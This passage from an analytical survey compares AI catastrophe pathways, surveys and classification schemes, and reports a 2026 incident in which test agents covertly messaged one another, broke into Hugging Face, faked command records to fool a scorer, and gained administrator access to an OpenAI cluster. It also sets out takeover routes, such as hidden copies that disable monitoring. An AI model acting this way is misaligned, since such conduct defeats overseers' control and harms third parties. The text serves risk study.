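The figures for the separate pathways are the same in every row, but the total varies by more than a factor of two. The last row could describe a world in which plotters rely on AI systems that later take power for themselves, or in which people gradually give up control to AI systems that then seize the rest. *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* (Sotala, 2016) gives a similar example, in which an AI could slowly acquire a great deal of power and then find a way to become far more powerful.

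The total doesn't show how much prevention would reduce the risk. Preventing the coups in the last row could remove up to eight of the ten percentage points if the coups cause the takeovers, but none if the takeovers would have happened anyway. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore recommends checking for alternative routes and shared weaknesses before concluding that blocking one pathway has reduced the overall risk.

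One catastrophe can also prevent another. Human extinction would rule out a later coup, and a collapse that destroyed the data centres would stop AI development, at least for a time. Suppose a takeover has a 10 percent chance of happening and, if it doesn't, a later coup has an 8 percent chance. The coup's overall probability is 0.9 × 8, or 7.2 percent, and the total risk is 17.2 percent. Preventing all takeovers would raise the chance of a coup to 8 percent, so the total risk would fall by 9.2 percentage points instead of 10.

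A smaller disaster could prevent a larger one by leading to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that safety technology stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody sees a reason to halt development, and in 2040 a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, people might have banned the research that led to the later system.

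Cappelen and colleagues recommend preparing to use any accident, or near-accident, to win support for a ban, though they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen. They also see some reason to prefer laws that hold developers liable after an accident over licensing systems meant to prevent one. That preference is a gamble, because it accepts more harm for the chance of a ban. A large accident could also exhaust governments and make later disasters more likely, as in Bales's polycrisis model.

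### The AI Safety Camp tree

A team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built an online tool that avoids double counting. As Herrington, Hindoian and colleagues, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, explain, users choose an event E, such as human extinction or an existential catastrophe, and a period, such as 30 years. They then divide the possible worlds into branches and set two kinds of probability: how likely each branch is, and how likely E is within it. For a branch A and its alternative, the tool calculates

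P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) + P(not A) × P(E | not A).

The branches at each level exclude one another and cover every possibility, so their contributions can be added. The second post in the *We made a map of the doom debate* series also calls them "independent", which is wrong because learning that one branch is true rules out the other.

The basic tree divides worlds four times:

1. AI makes the event more likely, or it doesn't.
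2. Where AI does, most of the danger comes from a single system or from several.
3. A single dangerous system has some internal model of the catastrophe, or it lacks one, like a simple missile-warning program with authority to retaliate.
4. A system that has such a model expects the catastrophe, or it causes one by mistake.

Building the tree made the team think more about powerful, otherwise aligned AI systems making terrible mistakes, and they came to consider such mistakes significantly more likely.

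The tool's sensitivity analysis calculates how much the total would change if the user changed one probability slightly and left the rest alone. Mathematically, this is the derivative of the total with respect to that probability. Suppose a user thinks there is an 80 percent chance that AI makes catastrophe more likely. In those worlds, the danger comes from several systems 60 percent of the time, with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, and from a single system 40 percent of the time, with a 25 percent risk. If the risk in the remaining worlds is 1 percent, the total is

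0.8 × (0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.25) + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.13.

Raising the risk from several systems by 10 percentage points, to 20 percent, would add 0.8 × 0.6 × 10, or 4.8 points, to the total. Raising the chance that the danger comes from a single system by 10 points would add 0.8 × (0.25 − 0.10) × 10, or 1.2 points. If this user is equally unsure about both estimates, they should spend more time on how dangerous several systems would be than on whether there will be one or several.

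A user may be more unsure of some probabilities than others. If the user thinks the risk from several systems is between 8 and 12 percent, the total can vary by only about 2 points. If the chance of a single system could be anywhere from 10 to 90 percent, the total can vary by almost 10 points. Herrington's team therefore lets users enter ranges and see which one contributes most to the uncertainty in the total. The results still describe the user's beliefs, and a probability can have a large effect on the total even if no one can change what it describes.

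The tool can also compare two people's trees and find the question where agreement would most narrow the gap between their totals. Agreement can also widen the gap, if the person who is more pessimistic overall is more optimistic about that question and adopts the other's answer. The tool includes trees for prominent figures, but an AI generated these from public statements and those people haven't endorsed them, so the trees are not evidence of what they believe.

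Readers objected that the tree omits takeoff speed, the difficulty of alignment and the chance of government action. One reader thought it was irrelevant whether a superintelligence has an internal model of catastrophe. The team replied that "AI" also includes much simpler programs, and that a structure meant for everyone will contain distinctions that matter only to some people. In *are we locked into p doom*, a project member describes another version whose branch about the outside world had two questions, both arguably settled already, so assigning them probabilities was almost meaningless.

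The branches of the basic tree also don't match well with the pathways that researchers usually debate. A rogue state armed by one powerful AI falls in the same branch as a single AI that seizes control for itself, although the two require different precautions. To compare human coups with AI takeovers, a user would have to divide that branch further, and the sensitivity analysis can't show that a distinction is missing.

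## How researchers divide the risk among pathways

Most surveys about AI catastrophe ask for a single probability that covers every pathway. A few ask which pathway would be responsible, or how much concern each scenario deserves.

### A survey from 2020

In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent a survey to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then say how likely each of these scenarios was to be the cause:

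- A single AI system with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Several AI systems that learned by accident to seek influence turn on people, as in Christiano's second story.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure, and people permanently lose some influence, as in his first story.
- AI makes a war between humans catastrophic.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI outside such a war.
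- Something else happens.

The answers don't measure how large the risk is. Someone who gave catastrophe a 1 percent chance could divide the risk among the pathways in the same way as someone who gave it a 90 percent chance.

*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021) found a median answer of between 10 and 12.5 percent for each of the five named scenarios and 20 percent for "other". Few respondents thought the scenarios were about equally likely, despite the similar medians. Nearly all (96 percent) gave at least one scenario 10 percent or less, and every scenario got 70 percent or more from at least one person. Respondents also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (a random answer) to 6 (complete certainty).

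The median respondent gave a total of 50 percent to the first three scenarios, in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals. Sixty-nine percent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the first one since entering the field. They may find a sudden takeover as believable as before but now expect another catastrophe to happen first.

The "Other" category is hard to interpret. Most of the scenarios respondents described under it had no public write-up, but some were variations on the named scenarios. The survey also came before Critch's production web and Kulveit and colleagues' paper on gradual disempowerment, so a respondent with either idea in mind had no obvious category to choose.

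Clarke, Carlier and Schuett acknowledged that the scenarios could overlap and called the results "signposts". When a reader asked whether one question combined the risk of using too much AI with the risk of using too little, the researchers confirmed that it did, because in both cases different decisions about AI would have prevented the catastrophe. Their reasoning is consistent, but the two risks call for opposite precautions.

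### Later rankings of particular risks

The closest thing to a successor is a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk over three rounds in late 2025. The experts gave AI with dangerous capabilities a 21.5 percent chance of doing catastrophic harm within five years if nobody took additional precautions. That was the highest figure among the five most severe risks. They gave competition between developers or states 16.6 percent. The other three risks were weapons and cyberattacks, centralized power, and false information.

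These figures provide little information about existential catastrophe. The study counted harm as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. Hurricane Katrina's losses were large enough to meet that definition. The study's categories also don't match the pathways. "Dangerous capabilities" includes harm from misuse, misalignment and accidents, so it covers parts of both takeover and deliberate mass killing, while competition is a cause of several pathways.

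In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) report that 20 of the 25 leading researchers interviewed in August and September 2025 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The interviewees' most frequent concerns were concentrated power and rapid progress out of public view. Automated research could help a misaligned system take over or help a company's leaders stage a coup, so naming it as a risk doesn't show which pathway worries a researcher more.

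AI Impacts, which has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks them how much concern particular scenarios deserve. Its 2023 survey covered 11 scenarios over the next 30 years, including authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (TIME, 2024). AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), 83 percent of respondents thought AI's help in spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. Between 69 and 72 percent thought the same about authoritarian control, growing inequality, and dangerous groups getting tools such as engineered viruses, and 46 percent did about a powerful AI with badly set goals.

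These percentages are shares of respondents, so they don't show that respondents thought false information was nearly twice as serious as misaligned AI. "Concern" also mixes likelihood with severity, so a researcher could worry about deepfakes because they are already common and about misaligned AI because it might cause human extinction. In the same survey, the median respondent gave a 10 percent probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, up from 5 percent in 2023.

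*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, from AI Impacts, includes two arguments about AI takeover: that capable AI agents will pursue bad goals, and that AI will dominate humans as humans dominate other animals. Two more are about people losing control, either because AI makes better decisions or because events move too fast. Another three are about dangerous new technologies, competition, and people using AI to impose values that others would hate. The remaining three, which don't describe a pathway, are that nobody understands how AI systems work, that very large changes bring large risks, and that experts are worried.

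According to a footnote, the ten arguments often concern the same scenario, so they aren't ten separate risks. The list also includes objections, such as that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't clearly dominate them. One reader asked how the right response would differ for each type of risk. Differences in response would be a better reason to separate the types than differences in wording.

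### Catastrophe and extinction in the 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, who exchanged arguments and could win money for accurate or persuasive forecasts. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. For AI, extinction included any outcome that left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, including the totals from the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

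| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Risks can rank differently for catastrophe than for extinction. Superforecasters thought that a nuclear catastrophe was about twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4 percent versus 2.13 percent), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction (0.38 percent versus 0.074 percent). This fits RAND's finding that a nuclear war would leave survivors, whereas an AI might keep going after the first attack.

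Dividing each group's median forecast for extinction by its median forecast for catastrophe suggests that superforecasters expected roughly 18 percent of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, and AI experts 25 percent. The two groups therefore disagreed much more about whether AI would cause a catastrophe than about whether a catastrophe would end in extinction. Some teams argued that extinction was unlikely because an AI would have no reason to hunt down people in remote places.

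Neither outcome includes a permanent loss of control without mass deaths, so the tournament's figures leave out most of the gradual pathway and much of the risk from coups.

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a regular panel of experts and superforecasters. In the May and June 2026 survey, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 if progress up to 2030 is rapid, and 2 percent if it is slow. A catastrophe again meant the deaths of more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. In the rapid scenario, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Experts attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30 percent in the slow one.

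The panel also considered smaller disasters, and its experts gave a 62 percent chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. They most often expected the cause to be either AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems. Deliberate human use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. This ranking might not hold for extinction, since a failed power grid can kill thousands of people without threatening the species.

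Experts gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Combined with the 62 percent, this implies about a 16 percent chance by then. Saeri and colleagues' experts gave a higher probability, 21.5 percent, of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities alone by late 2030, even though their threshold for deaths was a million instead of 50. Their definition also included harm to institutions, which may explain some of the gap. Still, the estimates seem to depend at least as much on the panel and the wording as on the risk being estimated.

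On concentrated power, the median expert estimated that if AI progresses rapidly, there is about a 25 percent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. That would be a grave setback for democracy, but it would not amount to a permanent regime that controls the world.

### Seeking agreement on threat models

Researchers can't easily agree on which pathway is most likely when each survey lists different ones. *Solving the Right Problem*, a project by the Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and the Future of Life Institute, aims to catalogue the existing threat models, identify gaps and disagreements, and work toward a consensus. Its first stage is a systematic review, a literature search that follows rules published in advance.

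The team searched academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and asked experts to suggest missing documents, including blog posts and book chapters. A document qualifies if it proposes or substantially develops a threat model of existential AI risk or a way to classify such models. The team excludes documents that only cite other people's models, discuss remedies without developing a model, or cover harms such as bias without connecting them to an existential outcome.

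In May 2026, the team was still collecting and screening documents. The review could establish which threat models exist and where they contradict each other, but the number of documents about a pathway won't show how likely it is. Respondents to the 2020 survey didn't consider takeover by a single AI much more likely than the other scenarios, even though it had received far more attention. The review's inclusion rules also favour people who have developed a threat model over people who doubt all of them, so agreement among the qualifying documents wouldn't mean that researchers in general agree.

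### Who answers, and how the question is worded

People who choose to answer questions about AI catastrophe may be unusually worried about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a Harvard audience that answered a version of AI Impacts' question before the event. The median answer was between 40 and 60 percent, compared with 5 percent among AI researchers in 2023. The organisers used slightly different wording and asked more than two years later, but they think self-selection probably explains part of the difference.

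The tournament had a similar problem. About 42 percent of its experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement that has long taken AI risk seriously, compared with 9 percent of superforecasters. About half the experts and 19 percent of the superforecasters dropped out.

Selection can also work in the other direction. AI Impacts sent its latest survey to nearly 20,000 addresses and got replies from about 10 percent. Portfolio reports that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less in the journals and conferences where AI Impacts found its contacts. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), the experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. This may be because learning about the subject makes people worry, or because people who already worry are more likely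 to learn about it.

The wording of a question can greatly change the answers. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about extinction, the median answer was 5 percent for one version of the question and one in 15 million for another, which used odds and gave examples of very unlikely events. An employee of the institute thought experts and superforecasters would be less susceptible, which is plausible, but wording did affect AI researchers' answers in AI Impacts' latest survey, as it had in the 2017 survey described earlier. The researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2042, but gave 2098 as the even-odds date for automating every occupation.

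Broad categories also make answers hard to interpret. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked language models AI Impacts' question and included "AI race" among the possible sources of risk. That category covers automated warfare, companies that make people dependent on AI, and evolution among AI systems that eventually displaces humanity, so two respondents could choose it while expecting different catastrophes. The 10 percent in the title also isn't independent support for the researchers' median, since language models learn from what people have written.

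### Forecasters without a track record

Before the tournament began, forecasting specialists Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that such tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because feedback on accuracy comes slowly and good short-term indicators of long-term outcomes are hard to find.

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI reached that level in July 2025. But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with their estimates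 of long-term risk, so we can't use these results to decide whose estimates of extinction risk to trust.

In a follow-up survey, superforecasters' median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225 percent, rising to 1 percent on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. Faster progress than they expected makes that assumption more likely, so by their own reasoning they should raise their estimate, though not to the level the experts gave.

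### Is it all speculation?

Even people who estimate the risk may doubt that their estimates mean much. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in 2026 that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade wasn't an unreasonable estimate. *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (International Business Times Australia, 2026) reports that he also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

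Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) make a broader criticism. They reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Several papers assume that dangerous AI will be conscious, and one predicts that it will develop motives once it becomes aware of its own mortality. Few consider infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Bareis and colleagues argue that nobody can prove or disprove such scenarios, and that speculating about them distracts from regulating the harms AI does now. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports similar complaints about neglected problems such as discrimination and threats to privacy and labour rights.

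The criticism about conscious machines doesn't apply to Carlsmith's argument, which requires planning and an understanding of power but not consciousness. Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024, before the main reports on AI-enabled coups and gradual disempowerment came out. Those reports are largely about institutions. Because they included only peer-reviewed work, Bareis and colleagues left out Christiano's and Critch's essays. Their point about proof is harder to answer, because a survey of beliefs can't supply the missing evidence.

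The usual reply is that governments and companies have limited resources, so they must choose what to work on. Saeri and colleagues cite risk-management standards that recommend setting priorities by likelihood and impact. Refusing to rank the pathways still involves a choice, because a government that spends nothing on one of them has in effect put it last.

In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania doubts that the numbers can help. In AI Impacts' latest survey, a quarter of researchers put the risk at 1 percent or less and another quarter at 25 percent or more, so he concludes that the field can't agree on anything. One reader replied that a 2 percent chance of extinction and a 17 percent chance call for much the same response, a serious effort to reduce the risk.

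That answer works well for the total risk but doesn't help much in choosing between pathways, because reducing one can increase another. The most likely risk also isn't necessarily the best one to spend money on. The tournament's superforecasters considered a nuclear catastrophe more likely than an AI catastrophe, yet they gave AI the largest share when they had to divide an extra $10,000 among the risks. They may have thought AI risk was underfunded, so an extra dollar could do more good there even if the danger was smaller.

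## What the models share and where they differ

An existential catastrophe is permanent, so every model of one has to explain why people fail to correct what is going wrong. In Carlsmith's model, AI systems resist correction. After a coup, the new rulers command the forces that might have removed them. In Critch's production web, a company that changes course loses business to its competitors. Accumulated crises weaken institutions until they can't respond, and an attack that causes extinction leaves no survivors.

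Most of the models also involve AI doing work that used to need people, such as soldiers, managers or laboratory experts. Evidence that AI can do this work is therefore a reason to consider several pathways more likely, but it doesn't show which is the most dangerous.

In the table below, an aligned AI is one that reliably does what its operator wants.

| Model | Whose intention drives the harm | Actors | Speed | Outcome | Would alignment prevent it? | Form of the estimate |
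|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking AI (Carlsmith) | The AI's | One or many AI systems | Fast or slow | Permanent disempowerment | Yes | Over 10% by 2070 |
| Superintelligence (MIRI) | The AI's | One AI is enough | Fast or slow, with a sudden end | Extinction | Yes | Above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon; no date |
| Cascade of failures (Christiano's second story) | The AI systems' | Many AI systems | Slow, then sudden | Disempowerment | Yes | None |
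| Production web (Critch) | Nobody's | Many companies | A few years or longer | Extinction | Disputed | None |
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Nobody's | Whole societies | Slow | Permanent loss of influence | Not by itself | One critic's guess: a tenth as likely as catastrophe from misaligned AI |
| Accumulated crises (Kasirzadeh) | Mixed | Many people and AI systems | Slow, then sudden | Irreversible collapse | Only in part | None |
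| Seizure of power (Davidson and colleagues) | The plotters' | A few people | Usually sudden | Permanent dictatorship | No, and it could help the plotters | From another writer: 23% that fewer than 25 people control the future, given superintelligence this century and obedient AI |
| Mass killing (RAND) | The attacker's | One AI or a few people | Sudden, or slow if it works through the climate | Extinction | Only if the attacker is an AI | A judgment about what is possible, with no probability |

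The estimates in the last column cover different outcomes and conditions, so the column isn't a ranking. A chain of separate steps is also easier to put numbers on than the feedback between many parts of society that Critch and Kasirzadeh describe, so the lack of an estimate for the production web doesn't mean it is less likely than a takeover.

Some of the answers about alignment would change for an AI trained to refuse seriously harmful orders.

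### Broad sorting schemes

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind groups severe risks by the kind of precaution they call for. It describes four areas:

- **Misuse:** a user deliberately has an AI system cause harm, against the developer's wishes.
- **Misalignment:** an AI system knowingly causes harm that its developer didn't intend.
- **Mistakes:** an AI system causes harm without realising that it will, as when it overloads a power line that needs repair.
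- **Structural risks:** the harm comes from interactions among people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls wouldn't have prevented it.

DeepMind acknowledges that the areas overlap and don't cover everything. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company, which would combine misalignment with misuse.

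A coup by an AI company's own leaders seems to fall outside all four areas. It isn't misuse, because the developer wants it to happen, and it isn't misalignment or a mistake, because the system knowingly does what its developer intends. It isn't structural either if one leader could prevent it by changing their mind. Defining the developer as the whole company makes little practical difference if nobody else there can stop the leaders.

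DeepMind plans only for misuse and misalignment. It leaves out structural risks because each may need its own remedy, often a new institution that no developer can create alone. It also leaves out mistakes because it expects testing and other ordinary safety engineering to make severe ones much less likely. The AI Safety Camp team came to take terrible mistakes by otherwise aligned systems more seriously. Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a mistake. DeepMind's definition covers only a short series of outputs that directly causes harm, so it would exclude an AI that sincerely gave a government bad advice for ten years.

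The International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment for governments, groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* lists the same scheme in its review of earlier work. A coup fits more easily into this scheme, because use can be malicious whatever the developer wants. A takeover by an AI system fits less well, because it would presumably count as a malfunction, alongside ordinary unreliability, even though a system that outwitted everyone would be extremely competent.

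The pathway-modelling paper itself describes each risk along seven dimensions:

| Dimension | Question |
|---|---|
| Intent | Does anyone intend the harm? |
| Competency | Does the AI succeed at something harmful, or fail at something useful? |
| Entity | Do people, AI systems or both cause the harm? |
| Polarity | Does it involve one agent or several? |
| Linearity | Do causes lead directly to effects, or through feedback loops? |
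| Reach | Does the harm spread to outsiders? |
| Order | Is it a direct effect or a knock-on effect? |

The same precaution can apply to several risks. Checking customers' identities could help against many kinds of intentional harm, and mapping how AI systems interact could help wherever several systems are involved.

None of the seven dimensions covers speed or permanence. The paper groups AI-enabled authoritarian control with biological weapons because both involve people intentionally using competent AI, although even a terrible epidemic would eventually end and a regime might not. Anyone concerned with existential risk would need an eighth dimension for whether people could recover.

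The paper also treats accumulated crises and gradual disempowerment as one risk, "gradual loss of control". It defines this as a weakening of society that ends in a critical event, which is Kasirzadeh's model. But it illustrates the risk with people losing their jobs and autonomy, which can happen without such an event. Its historical example is the Flash Crash of May 2010, when automated trading helped erase almost $1 trillion from American share prices before they rebounded, all within half an hour. The crash is a good example of hidden fragility, but not of a permanent loss of control.

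The labels are hard to apply consistently, even within the paper. Its discussion of gradual loss of control calls both competency and order "variable", but its summary table lists the risk as competent and first-order.

### Finer differences between takeovers

Takeover models differ in whether AI capabilities jump suddenly, whether one system or many end up in control, and how the systems' goals go wrong. Developers might train a system toward a bad target, or the system might learn a goal unrelated to the target.

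A sudden takeover can involve several AIs. In Critch's "flash economy", the fast version of his story, several systems become superintelligent within months. To avoid fighting, they divide the Earth and the space above it into cone-shaped sectors. People enjoy free housing and luxury goods for a year before discovering that they can no longer stop the machines. Daniel Kokotajlo describes the opposite combination, a single dominant AI without a sudden jump in progress. Progress is still fast, and many AI systems work throughout the economy. Then one of them buys more computing power, improves itself and pulls ahead until it can defeat everyone else.

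How easily one AI system could pull ahead of its rivals depends on whether copying speeds up as much as research. Suppose AI makes research 100 times faster. If rivals still need a year to copy a discovery, a one-year lead would equal a century of progress at today's pace. But if copying also becomes 100 times faster, getting a year ahead would be as hard as getting a century ahead is now. Copying probably wouldn't speed up as much as research, because it depends partly on slower human institutions. A faster takeoff would therefore make a single winner more likely, though nobody knows by how much.

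How long the world seems fine depends partly on how the AI systems' goals go wrong. In another of Christiano's stories, developers train AI systems to make things look good to human judges. A factory's AI colludes with the auditors' AI to report revenue that doesn't exist, so people install better sensors and penalise collusion. These fixes work until the systems are so capable that controlling the sensors is easier than improving the world. The systems then have a reason to disempower or kill anyone who might interfere.

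AI systems have to keep conditions good, or at least make them look good, for longer when their training target captures more of what people value. The production web has less need to do this because its companies aim at output rather than human approval. A system whose goals are unrelated to its training target has even less need, since it only has to stop people from regaining control. If a single superintelligence takes over quickly, however, the origin of its goals would make little difference to the result.

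### The production web under each scheme

Critch's story shows how much the choice of scheme matters, because each one suggests a different remedy.

| Scheme | Classification of the production web | Remedy this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's four areas | Structural risk | Rules that bind every company |
| Three headings | Systemic risk, or a malfunction if the AI systems have the wrong goals | Depends on the heading |
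| Seven dimensions | Unintentional and competent, with several agents and feedback loops | Mapping and limiting interactions between AI systems |
| Takeover variables | Slow takeover by many systems with a bad training target | Better training targets |

DeepMind's 2022 grid sorted threat models by technical cause and put the production web under specification gaming. This is consistent with DeepMind's later classification, since a scenario can have both a technical cause and a structural one. But readers who saw only one scheme might try different remedies, either fixing the AI systems of the companies in the scenario, if they saw the earlier scheme, or regulating those companies, if they saw the later one.

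The main question is still whether companies would cooperate to protect the air and water if their AI systems did exactly what the owners wanted. If so, the production web is mainly a misalignment problem that looks structural. Calling the story either a "takeover" or a "structural risk" assumes part of the answer.

Threats are also hard to classify by who they would affect. The pathway-modelling paper lists gradual loss of control as "internalized", meaning it mostly affects the people involved. But in the production web, people who never dealt with the companies would also run out of oxygen.

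### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test, called ExploitGym, measured how well the agents could hack software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards and had meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research on its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigation found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI hadn't planned to release, and the rest were copies of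 GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

METR found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automated scorer, not to steal the answers, which they already had a way to produce. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, in which the weakness they were supposed to exploit couldn't be exploited. They believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer as well as the answer itself. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so they could have cheated simply by submitting the answers.

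OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) supports the claim that impossible tasks mattered. Before the incident, the company's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

### Specification gaming and power-seeking

The incident fits even the strict definition of specification gaming, which requires training to have rewarded the misbehaviour. OpenAI found that during a training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly searched for hidden files and probed the limits of their tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. OpenAI says only that this may have contributed to the attack, but it is the most direct explanation available.

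The secret messages may have a different cause. OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate on shared tasks, and it believes they kept cooperating when they were supposed to work alone. If so, this resembles goal misgeneralization, because cooperation was the right behaviour on the shared tasks. Both causes seem to have played a part, as in DeepMind's 2022 consensus model.

In 2023, Hadshar found no public example of misaligned power-seeking by an AI system, but this incident is a strong candidate. The agents behaved as instrumental convergence predicts. They collected passwords and took control of other people's computers because this might help them pass a test. OpenAI found that some stopped thinking about their own tasks and tried to gain access that would be useful to the group.

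A commenter on Ajeya Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) suggested that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description, because the agents were just trying very hard to complete a task. But Carlsmith's argument never required AI to want power for its own sake. The better reason to be cautious about the term is that the agents' goal was so narrow. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR studied contained faked records of commands, and whenever agents explained why they wanted to tamper with the records, they said it was to fool the scorer, not people, which does not suggest a plan to control humanity.

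The incident also bears on Thorstad's claim that an agent's other values can restrain it. Some agents refused to take part and called the attack unethical. But 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 percent of them soon joined. METR nevertheless found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

That group was far from typical, because most of its members had already been looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the test, so the 700 attackers were at most 3.5 percent of them. Most of the others never found the message board, and we can't tell how many would have joined if they had. The model's "practical alignment", to use Carlsmith's term, also depended heavily on its circumstances. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and controls it uses for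 ChatGPT, attempts to break into infrastructure became more than 100 times rarer.

### Interaction among agents

Working together made the agents more dangerous. METR found that the group achieved things a single agent probably couldn't have, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments. Before it submitted its answer and stopped running, one agent set traps that would later send the others information about the scorer.

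Shah's argument about short training tasks would lead us to expect current systems to seek only immediate reward. An agent that gives up its own score to help others isn't simply maximising its reward, which counts against this view. However, recruiters often chose agents that had little time left or expected the scorer to disqualify them anyway, so the sacrifice may have seemed small.

Agents also weakened one another's restraint. One agent recognised that it shouldn't run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems and stopped, but when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as permission and continued. Carlsmith hoped that different misaligned systems might obstruct one another. Some agents did interfere with each other's work, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but cooperation was much more common.

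Nearly all the agents were copies of one model, so the incident is only weak evidence about how systems from competing companies would behave. The copying also makes DeepMind's definition of a structural risk ambiguous here. Correcting one agent wouldn't have prevented the attack, but correcting the model that nearly all of them shared might have. Whether the incident was structural therefore depends on whether we count each agent as a system, which gives 1,200, or each model, which gives two.

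### What the incident can't decide

Cotra, who took part in METR's investigation and whose takeover model appeared earlier, feels that the incident is more than halfway from the cheating of six months before to a full AI takeover. She expects agents to be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company within another six months. Such a group could recruit newer models, disable monitoring and eventually control the company's research. Governments and armies might by then depend on the same systems.

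Cotra's 50 percent is her impression of how far AI behaviour has moved, not a probability. The scale has no agreed units, and the remaining distance could be much harder to cover. One reader listed possible ways for AI to take over, including a robot uprising and superhuman nanotechnology, and doubted that most of them would be available within six months. Another took Cotra to mean that only the first step, the hidden group, would be possible by then. That reading makes her prediction easier to believe and to test.

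METR didn't investigate how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and one would need to know both to choose between Cotra's account of training and Yudkowsky and Soares's. Its evidence also mainly covers 7 to 13 July, but agents went on to gain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own computing clusters by 19 July.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said that their models hacked real systems during testing. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR has documented 44 incidents in which AI agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. But we can't calculate a rate from that count without knowing how many agents ran without an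 incident, and even a large number of escapes wouldn't help us estimate how likely a president is to attempt a coup.

### Warning shots and pauses

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", but it had missed smaller ones. In late May, an internal team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 27 June led staff to a test in which agents were using a message board, but the staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI took the affected software offline on 5 July. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day the agents had built a new message board.

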